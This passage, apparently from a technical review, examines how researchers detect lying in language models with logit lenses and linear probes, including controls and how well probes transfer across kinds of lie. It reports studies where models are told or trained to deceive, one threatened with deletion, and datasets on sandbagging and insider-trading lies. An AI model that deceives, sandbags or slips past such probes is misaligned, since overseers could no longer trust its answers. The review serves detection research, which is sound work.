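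The controls show that the false name's direction helps to produce the false answer. The failure of the probe's direction shows that a probe can read a label from a state along a direction that doesn't control the answer. But the corrections don't show that the model had already worked out the true answer and then suppressed it. The researchers removed "London" at every position, including where the prompt mentions it, which may have weakened the false premise itself. The model could then have worked out "Paris" from "capital of France" for the first time. On an automatic check, removing the logit lens direction for the false name corrected 12 answers and removing the Jacobian one corrected 13, so the choice of lens mattered little here.

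### Counting words for falsity

A model might also represent a claim as false without representing the true answer. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) looked for this in Qwen3-8B by counting, at each position and layer, how many of the top ten tokens under the Jacobian lens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The word list had 15 English and 35 Chinese terms because Qwen's lens readings contain both languages.

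They compared the original model with models trained to accept false facts. One kind was trained on 10,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a single false fact as true. Another was trained on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each document's fact placed in a tag in the prompt, so that the model would learn to accept any new fact in that tag. The table gives the average number of falsity words in layers 16 to 28, just after the model processed the tagged fact.

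| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model clearly separates true from false facts, and training on one false fact removes the signal mainly for that fact. Sutradhar and Roger got about the same results when they built a new lens for each trained model. This suggests that the low counts didn't arise because training had changed the model's internal states too much for the original lens to work.

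The number of falsity words also correlated with behavior, though not consistently. After a user said twice that the fact was wrong, the original model still maintained it in 0.6% of conversations, while the models trained to accept facts in the tag did so in 47 to 55%. One of these trained models was less likely to maintain facts with more falsity words (a correlation of −0.37). It had received extra training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning its source, and before that training the correlation was close to zero.

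A high count doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding knowledge, since the original model often says openly that a false fact is wrong. A model that keeps asserting a claim while the lens shows "false" is more relevant to lying. Telling the model to lie is a poor way to test this, because the prompt itself mentions falsehood and could put such words in the reading. It would be better to give the model an incentive to mislead someone without mentioning lying.

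### From availability to suppression

Finding the true token in a state shows that the state contains information pointing to the true answer, but the model may not have chosen that answer or used it to produce the lie. Not finding the token is only weak evidence that the information is absent, as Nyoma's low recovery rate in GPT-2 suggests. If the model prepares a lie at the formatting tokens before its reply, as the work by Huan and colleagues suggests, the true answer may also have appeared and disappeared before the usual read position.

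The probability of the true answer can clearly rise and then fall without the model suppressing that answer. Suppose "Canberra" has a score of 5 and "Melbourne" a score of 3 in a middle layer, and that the final scores are 5 and 8. If we count only these two cities, the probability of "Canberra" falls from 88% to 5% because the later layers raised the score of "Melbourne", while the score of "Canberra" stayed the same. To show suppression, a researcher would need to find that the score of "Canberra" falls relative to words that play no part in the answer, such as "Oslo". Disabling the components that lower it should then restore the true answer.

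Swapping the true answer for the false one inside the model could test whether the model uses the true answer to produce the lie. In the question that offers Canberra and Wellington as the capital of Australia, the model would again be told to answer incorrectly. The researcher would then replace the "Canberra" direction in the middle layers with the "Wellington" direction, much as Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant". If later layers produce the lie by switching from the answer they receive to the other option, the output should change from "Wellington" to "Canberra". If "Canberra" was only an association, the model should still say "Wellington".

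The swap would show that the lie depends on the true answer, but not that lying takes extra computation. The researcher would also have to show that the truthful control question, "Which city is not the capital of Australia?", doesn't produce the same rise and fall or respond to the same swap.

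## Training a linear probe on truthful and false answers

The logit lens shows only tokens, so researchers can use it to look for "Canberra" but not for a property such as whether a statement is true. With a linear probe, they can test for any property they can label. Most researchers train a separate probe on each layer and plot accuracy by layer, which shows where in the model the label becomes readable.

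### From saved states to a score

The procedure is much the same in most studies:

1. Run the model on each statement or question, under a truthful and a lying instruction, and save the residual stream after every layer at one read position.
2. Give each run a label of 1 or 0, for example 1 if the statement is true.
3. Put about 80% of the facts in a training set and the rest in a test set.
4. Fit the probe to the training states from one layer.
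5. Measure its accuracy or AUROC on the test states from the same layer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other layer.

The score has to come from the test set because a probe can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything useful. Each state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights can almost always separate 4,096 examples or fewer, even if the labels are random. Training sets are often smaller than that. For example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used a training set of 1,116 statements about cities.

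All runs about the capital of Australia should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe could learn from a truthful run that a sentence about Canberra has the label 1, and then recognize the same sentence in a lying run in the test set. Long and colleagues were stricter and tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data.

High probe test scores depend on what the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

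Researchers have no standard token position for reading a model's internal states. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the period at the end of each statement. When they used the last word, the states sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" fell together whether they were true or false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) averages over tokens because that worked best, while Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that combining positions made their probes worse.

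### Logistic regression and the difference of means

The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in the state h into a probability:

P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

Here y is the correct label of a training example, p is the probability the probe gives to label 1, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit when the probe can separate the training data perfectly.

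The difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. It subtracts the average state of the examples labeled 0 from the average state of those labeled 1:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new state is θ · (h − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means label 1. Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the training set has two true and two false statements:

| Statement | State | Score with θ = (2, 0) | First number minus second |
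| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, famous city | (7, 5) | 6 | 2 |
| True, obscure city | (3, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| False, famous city | (5, 5) | 2 | 0 |
| False, obscure city | (1, 1) | −6 | 0 |

The averages are (5, 3) for the true statements and (3, 3) for the false ones, so θ is (2, 0) and m is (4, 3). The probe gets two of the four statements wrong because fame also raises the first number. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of fame and separates the statements perfectly. Logistic regression would find this solution, with weights in the direction (1, −1).

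Logistic regression finds the combination of numbers that best predicts the label, while the difference of means finds what changes in the state when a false statement becomes true. Here, that change is an increase of 2 in the first number. For centered states, Marks and Tegmark give a corrected score, θ · Σ⁻¹h, where Σ describes how the states vary within each group. With enough data and equally spread groups, this score uses the same direction as logistic regression.

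The choice between difference of means and logistic regression matters most if a researcher wants to change the model's state as well as read it. Marks and Tegmark trained both probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to a model's states for false Spanish translations. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction closed 77% of the gap between how the model judged false and true translations, and the logistic regression direction closed 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 58% and 55%.

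### Four labels that are easy to confuse

A study of lying can use at least four labels, and two of them may be identical in the data. Suppose a model has to judge statements about Australia's capital as "True" or "False" and always follows its instructions:

| Instruction and statement | Statement is true | Model will say "True" | Model was told to lie | Answer is a lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
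| Truthful, "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful, "The capital is Sydney" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lying, "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lying, "The capital is Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a probe accurately predicts from the model's state whether a statement is true, that state contains information about the statement's truth. The model might not use that information, and the probe could be just as accurate on a model that never lies.

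A high score on whether the model will say "True" means that the probe can predict the coming answer from the model's state. In truthful runs, that answer always matches the truth of the statement, so a probe trained only on those runs could be detecting either one. Jayabahu shows that such a probe can fail badly once the model starts to deceive.

The easiest label for a probe to predict is usually whether the model was told to lie, because the prompt contains a word such as "lie" or "incorrectly". Even a perfect score may show only that this word affected the model's hidden state.

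The most interesting label is whether the answer is a lie, but in a model that always follows instructions, this label is identical to whether the model was told to lie. The two labels differ in a model that sometimes disobeys, like the larger Llama model that Long and colleagues tested. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish that model's lies from its true answers, using only runs in which it was told to lie. The instruction would then be the same in every run, although the model might lie more often about some facts than others.

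The table also shows that a linear probe can't detect lies from the truth of the statement and the answer the model is about to give alone. An answer is a lie when the two differ, and no weighted sum of them is high in both cases where they differ and low in both cases where they match. If a linear probe does detect lies, the state must contain other information, which could simply be the instruction.

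### Reading the truth under an instruction to lie

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their truthful, neutral and lying instructions. They used the answer that the instruction called for as the label, but the models didn't always give that answer. Under the lying instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still judged 32% of negated statements correctly, and Gemma-2-9B judged 44% correctly.

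A probe can predict the instructed answer from the truth of the statement alone, so these probes measure how easily that truth can be read from the model's activations under each instruction. They don't measure when the model arrives at its false answer.

In the layer-by-layer results, most of the accuracy peaks come later than the layers the researchers highlight, which are layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The table gives the peaks for logistic regression and for a second method that separates truth from the effect of the word "not".

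| Model | Instruction | Peak with logistic regression | Peak with the second method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Truthful | Layer 16 (77%) | Layer 17 (84%) |
| Llama | Neutral | Layer 21 (76%) | Layer 16 (86%) |
| Llama | Lying | Layer 16 (71%) | Layer 15 (80%) |
| Gemma | Truthful | Layer 29 (80%) | Layer 26 (86%) |
| Gemma | Neutral | Layer 29 (78%) | Layer 26 (86%) |
| Gemma | Lying | Layer 21 (76%) | Layer 24 (87%) |

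The logistic regression figures have standard deviations of four to six percentage points, so their exact peaks mean little. The second method is much more stable, and in both models its accuracy peaks two layers earlier under the lying instruction than under the truthful one. If a later peak indicated more computation, this would suggest that lying takes less computation than telling the truth. The difference is weak evidence either way, because accuracy is almost flat around these peaks and the results for Gemma stop at layer 32 of 42.

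In this study, a small number of sparse-autoencoder features flipped between the truthful and lying instructions. In Llama, one of the features that changed most at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, while one at layer 32 was active mainly under the lying one.

Long and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers suppress the true answer and later ones strengthen the false answer. But the features at layers 16 and 32 are different, so this isn't one feature reversing. The truthful prompt also calls the model "honest" and the lying prompt calls it "dishonest", and the features might respond to those words. The researchers didn't test whether removing any features changed the answer.

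### Model size and the number of directions

Boxo and colleagues tested longer falsehoods by having four Qwen 2.5 chat models and two DeepSeek reasoning models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the model's state at the final position.

The probes did little better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy reached about 80% on the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and 90% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then fell slightly.

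Probes may do worse on smaller models because those models know fewer of the answers. If a model doesn't know which option is right, there is no reason to expect its states to differ between a true and a false argument. Boxo and colleagues filtered questions by how much they relied on factual recall and how persuasive the options were, but this doesn't establish that each model knew the answer. Smaller models also followed the instructions less well. An automatic judge classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest.

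The researchers counted the directions that encode the label by training a probe, removing its direction from all the states, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models.

A hundred directions may not be a hundred separate signs of deception. In the two-number example, truth changes only the first number. Logistic regression uses the direction (1, −1). If we remove that direction, the sum of the two numbers remains, which is 12 and 4 for the true statements and 10 and 2 for the false ones. A second probe can use the sum to reach an AUROC of 0.75, so this method would count two directions for a single change. If we instead remove the difference-of-means direction, only the second number remains. It is 5 and 1 in both groups,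 so a second probe could do no better than chance.

### Three stages on the way to a lie

*Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) describes three stages in how a model's internal states change when it lies, based on 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used science statements that the models could judge correctly and told the models either to answer honestly or to lie. They plotted the internal states at the last position along the directions in which those states varied most, and did not train probes.

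In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the truthful and lying runs split into two groups at around layer 8 or 9. True and false statements separated within each group at around layer 13 or 14. The direction from false to true statements was at first the same in both groups, but the two groups' directions began to diverge at about layers 13 to 15 and were opposite by about layer 19. Yang and colleagues found a similar rotation in a newer Llama model.

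The researchers conclude that the model first computes the correct answer, even when told to lie, and then inverts it. They also report that the third stage reliably predicts whether a model can lie. A small model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, went through the first two stages but never lied, and its two directions stayed nearly parallel through the last layer.

However, the reversal is what we should expect whenever a model gives opposite answers under the two instructions. Suppose the state has one number for whether the statement is true and another for whether the model will say "True". Moving from a false statement to a true one changes the first number by a. It changes the second by b in truthful runs and by −b in lying runs, because the answers are reversed. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite, is then

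(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

As the model gets closer to its output, information about the statement might fade while information about the answer grows:

| a (truth) | b (answer) | Direction in truthful runs | Direction in lying runs | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |

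The truthful and lying directions turn by the same amount, although on a plot only the lying direction seems to rotate. The model adds an answer component, b, of equal size in both kinds of run. It may need an extra step to work out the false answer, but the cosine similarity would be the same either way. This also explains the result for Qwen-1.8B. A model that gives the same answers under both instructions adds b with the same sign each time, so the directions stay parallel.

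Directions can also reverse when the model has not been told to lie. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes nearly always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

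A reasoning model that lied without a reversal seems to contradict the three-stage account. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) threatened QwQ-32B, a model with 64 layers, with deletion if it told the truth. It lied at least 60% of the time on every topic. The first stage lasted until layer 43 or 44 and the second until layer 51 or 52, but then the true and false groups in the lying runs moved back together instead of reversing. The researchers suggest that this may reflect an internal conflict. A simpler explanation is that the state was read at the end of the prompt, where it may not yet contain an answer because QwQ writes out its reasoning before it says "Yes" or "No".

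### Why a readable label is not a measure of work

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much computation the model did. If two groups of states differ by 0.01 in one direction and each has a spread of 0.001, a probe can separate them almost perfectly. It can do the same if they differ by 100 with a spread of 10, although the difference is 10,000 times as large. The size of a change doesn't measure computation either, because a layer performs the same arithmetic whether it changes the state a little or a lot.

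A probe can also detect a label that the model doesn't act on. One of the Mistral models in Jayabahu's game always gave rivals the same value. A probe at the last layer could still predict which letter a correct lie required, with an AUROC of 0.975, although the model failed to give that letter almost half the time.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers for every model and dataset it tests, using probes that only classify statements as true or false. The slight fall in later layers that Boxo and colleagues found could therefore be part of how models process statements in general, rather than specific to lying.

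The layer where a label first becomes readable is more informative, because it can show that the model needed the earlier layers to compute something. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4, although the failure on negated statements suggests that they were not yet detecting truth itself. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12. Labels for statements that required counting several cities also became readable late.

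To apply this to lying, a researcher needs answer labels that can't be predicted by reversing the truth, such as random letter codes like Jayabahu's. The model could judge whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and reply "K" for true and "L" for false in some runs, and the other way round in others. The truth of the statement would then not be enough to predict the letter. If the letter became readable at layer 20 in truthful runs and layer 23 in lying runs, that would suggest the lie took extra steps, provided that an equally complex instruction leading to a true answer did not cause the same delay. The two probes should also have the same amount of training data, because a probe with less data is usually less accurate and could make the letter seem to appear later.

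## Checking what a probe has learned

A probe trained only on truthful runs may have learned either the truth of a statement or the model's coming answer, because the two match there unless the model makes a mistake. They come apart when the model lies:

| | Truthful run | Lying run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement is true | Model says "True", state (1, 3) | Model says "False", state (1, −3) |
| Statement is false | Model says "False", state (−1, −3) | Model says "True", state (−1, 3) |

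In these made-up states, the first number depends on whether the statement is true and the second on the answer the model is about to give, which has a larger effect. A difference-of-means probe fitted on the truthful runs has the direction (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). In the lying runs, the true statement scores 2×1 + 6×(−3) = −16 and the false one scores 16, so the probe's AUROC for detecting truth is 0.

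We can still read the truth from the first number. If we fit the same kind of probe on all four states, the second number cancels out of the averages. The direction becomes (2, 0), and the AUROC in the lying runs rises to 1. A score near 0 is therefore no evidence that the truth has been lost or hidden.

### Fitting a probe on both kinds of run

Jayabahu tested this with the ally-and-rival game, in which the model should lie only to rivals. One probe learned to predict the secret bit from ally trials only, and another learned from ally and rival trials together. Jayabahu then scored both on about 150 held-out rival trials per run. These are the AUROCs at the final layer:

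| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
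| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The Mistral model gave every rival the same value, so its answers to rivals didn't depend on the bit. This may be why the ally-only probe still worked. In the models where that probe failed, it was usually perfect in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones, as we would expect if information about the answer builds up toward the output.

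Fitting a new probe for each condition can also produce differences that come from the probes themselves. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on its rival trials, while a single probe from another version stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986. Long and colleagues compare separate probes for truthful and lying instructions, so some of the difference could likewise come from the probes. But keeping one probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu moved a probe to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

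The study has several limits, most of which Jayabahu states. The main game gives the bit in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy. In the version where the model must infer the bit, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and later reached 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in that version. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. Fitting it requires labeled lies, which someone monitoring a model may not have. The results also don't establish that the model uses the bit the probe finds. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the internal states of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A larger addition changed many answers in Qwen2.5-14B, but it may only have biased that model toward one value.

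### Random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by giving each word a random label and training a second probe to predict it. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracy selectivity. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that identify parts of speech:

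| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network failed this check because it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 and 31.4).

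Selectivity depends on the model's states as well as on how well the probe can memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned random labels much worse from a model with random weights than from a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a random-label task is pure memorization, which makes it unlike a real language task.

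In a study of lying, we could give each fact a random label, train a probe on some of the facts, and test it on the rest. The AUROC should then be about 0.5, and a higher value would suggest that training facts have leaked into the test set. The probes in *Refit the Probe* (2026) passed this kind of check. On a task with two equally common labels, probes trained on shuffled labels had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while those trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate.

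Fully random labels don't reveal whether a probe is only detecting the instruction to lie. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control for this, shuffling labels only among states at the same token position. A probe that relies only on position then does equally well on real and shuffled labels. The paper's real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

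For lies, the equivalent control is to shuffle labels among runs with the same prompt. If a model always lies when told to and never otherwise, all runs with a given prompt have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and the probe can't score higher than its control.

### A baseline that reads only the text

Another check is to train a classifier on the words alone. Researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), this baseline detected sycophantic answers from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. The probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better, so they may have relied partly on wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline scored lower, at 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes were 0.03 to 0.08 better.

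*The Point of No Return* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for internal states over text in predicting the point in a model's written reasoning where it commits to deceiving. The text baseline performed close to chance, while internal states carried a useful signal.

The baseline should use all the text before the read position, including the prompt, because the word "lie" there could be enough for a perfect score.

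### Negated statements and changed templates

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural network probes on the internal states of LLaMA 30B for statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". They tested the probes on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six results were worse than chance. The probes still performed poorly when the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements on another topic.

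They conclude that the probes had learned a property that matches truth only in the training data. That property might be "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" or "found in textbooks". Training on both affirmative and negated statements rules out the first, but a probe could still learn others.

von Klinski and colleagues found one that does. They asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, for example, and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The correct answer breaks the formatting instruction, and the incorrect one follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe trained on affirmative and negated statements had an AUROC of 0.070 on such pairs. It almost always rated the answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. Nearly all the other existing probes they tested also scored below 0.5.

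Changing the subject of the lies is a weaker check than changing the prompt. Nyoma's probes trained on one subject had AUROCs of 1.000 on the others, but every lie used the same role-play template. Nyoma notes that a stricter test would use another form of deception.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested whether probes trained on single statements also work on conversations. In two models with eight billion parameters each, the probes worked well on short conversations that ended with a true or false statement, but poorly when unrelated small talk followed the statement.

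Ending every conversation with the same request to consider whether it contained lies greatly improved the results. A request to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the failure therefore came from differences in the last text before the read position, which is a good reason to keep that text the same in truthful and lying runs.

### Searching many layers

Testing a probe on every layer and reporting only the best result makes the probe look better than it is. With 50 true and 50 false statements, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 32 independent useless probes would average about 0.62. Neighboring layers have similar states, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still produce an apparent peak by chance.

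One solution is to choose the layer on separate validation data, as von Klinski and colleagues do for most of their probes. Another is to shuffle the labels, search all the layers, record the best score and repeat this many times. The best score with the real labels should be higher than at least 95% of the best scores with shuffled labels. If researchers instead test each layer for significance, they can use the Holm correction. With 32 layers, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/32, the next below 0.05/31, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

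In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) chose each model's middle layer in advance and marked any layers they picked later. The choice of layer mattered a lot for Qwen2.5-72B, where one of their detectors stayed near chance through about the first 70% of the model's layers and then reached 0.852 at a layer they picked after seeing the results.

They also compared each direction with 1,000 random ones, because an untrained direction can have an AUROC far from 0.5. On one dataset, the top 2.5% of random directions had AUROCs above 0.926. This can happen when lies and honest answers differ in something that affects much of the state, such as wording. An AUROC of 0.9 would be weak evidence on that dataset, even without a search over layers.

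### Transfer to other kinds of lie

The hardest check is to test a probe on a kind of lie missing from its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell whether the model had been told to be honest or to deceive while it processed the same factual statement. The choice of the pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

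The paper then tested probes on ten deception datasets. The usual instruction pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. Choosing a different pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on lies about known facts from the MASK benchmark, where a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the best pair. In a fairer test on synthetic data, they matched each probe to a type of deception in advance. The matched probe beat the usual one for 12 of 16 types but ranked among the top three for only eight. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, but the training label was the instruction in the prompt, so the probes may only be detecting the effects of particular wordings.

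*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a more extreme failure in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Probes were trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced. In one dataset, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On that dataset, five types of probe had AUROCs of only 0.12 to 0.19 at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. Probes trained on the same dataset, using a follow-up question about deception, reached 0.94 and 0.95.

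The wording of these denials offers a simpler explanation than Moustafa and colleagues' inference that the model represents them in the opposite way to fabrications. Al Zami and colleagues found that in the Llama-3.3-70B version of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies denied knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Treating every denial as a lie therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's internal states. A probe that treated every denial as honest would score 0.084, even if the model had no reversed representation of lying. The proportions differ for Mistral's answers, but the same explanation could apply.

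To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They tested persona directions, which are the differences between a model's average states when it plays deceptive and honest characters. On Llama, the three main directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, within the range of random directions, whose upper limit was 0.733.

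A knowledge direction did better, scoring 0.793. It comes from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It also scored above the random range in Mistral (0.840 against a limit of 0.755) and narrowly in Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not in Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. Even where it works, the direction may detect only whether the model knows the answer, not whether it is lying. The lies and honest denials are also responses to different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

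In three of the four models, however, a persona direction transferred across kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset. In Llama, its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for the probes. In Qwen, the persona direction did worse, at 0.453 compared with 0.559 for the probes, and making Qwen play the characters more consistently did not remove the gap.

The studies also seem to disagree about how much the choice of layer matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that it hardly mattered, but that analysis covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma and left out lies about hazardous knowledge. On those lies, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40. A researcher who tested only layer 20 could have concluded that the signal was reversed.

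### Is there no single lie signal, or too little variety in training?

The failures could mean that models have no single internal signal for lying, or that one exists but probes trained on a narrow set of examples learn something else.

The gains from matching probes to types of deception support the first reading. So does *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics each worked well on the other four types, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. After the researchers removed directions that worked for many types, they still found directions that worked for one type and were close to chance on the others.

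The same paper reports a similar failure on statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, but that result depends on the dataset's unusual labels. A true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one, so a perfect truth probe should score near 0.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from changing how probes are trained and seeing whether they transfer better. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also restricted the probes to a few principal components, the directions in which the training states vary most.

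| Test dataset | Full state | Components chosen using test labels | Components chosen by description | Probe trained on the test dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 | 0.869 |

With 8 to 15 components, probes that learned their weights only from role-playing lies performed almost as well as probes trained on the test dataset. The states therefore contained a usable signal that the original probe had missed. But finding those components required labels from the test dataset. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the resulting probes closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The third dataset, where a model is asked to confirm what it did, provides little evidence because the original probe already reached 0.874.

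Von Klinski and colleagues added questions to the training data with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and trained the probe to rate the factually correct answer as true even though it broke the instruction. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, and its AUROC never fell below 0.900 on the persona tests in three models. It also scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which is less surprising because they designed the training data to remove that confusion.

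A high score from a probe trained on the same type it is tested on supports neither reading, since probes trained this way could use a different cue for each type. A high score after training on every type at once is only slightly better evidence. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained this way worked on all the types. But each state has 8,192 numbers, so one probe could combine several cues that each work for a single type, which the paper suggests as a possible explanation.

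Leaving out a type during training is a better test. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, the average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on only one dataset. Excluding the denials of hazardous knowledge raised these averages to 0.915 and 0.758. Narrow training therefore explains much of the failure in Llama, although the larger amount of data may also have helped. The denials remained difficult even with broader training.

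More varied training data doesn't always help. In Moustafa and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. But all three came from the same source, so mixing them may have added little variety in the situations or prompts. Al Zami and colleagues found that averaging over ten families of role-play questions gave a slightly worse persona direction than the best single family (0.881 against 0.911), although choosing the best family after seeing the results favors that family.

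The two readings are compatible, because a model can have both a signal common to many lies and others specific to one kind. On either reading, if a probe finds a difference in one layer with a single lying instruction, researchers should repeat the test on lying prompts that were not used to train the probe before concluding that the model does extra work in that layer to lie.

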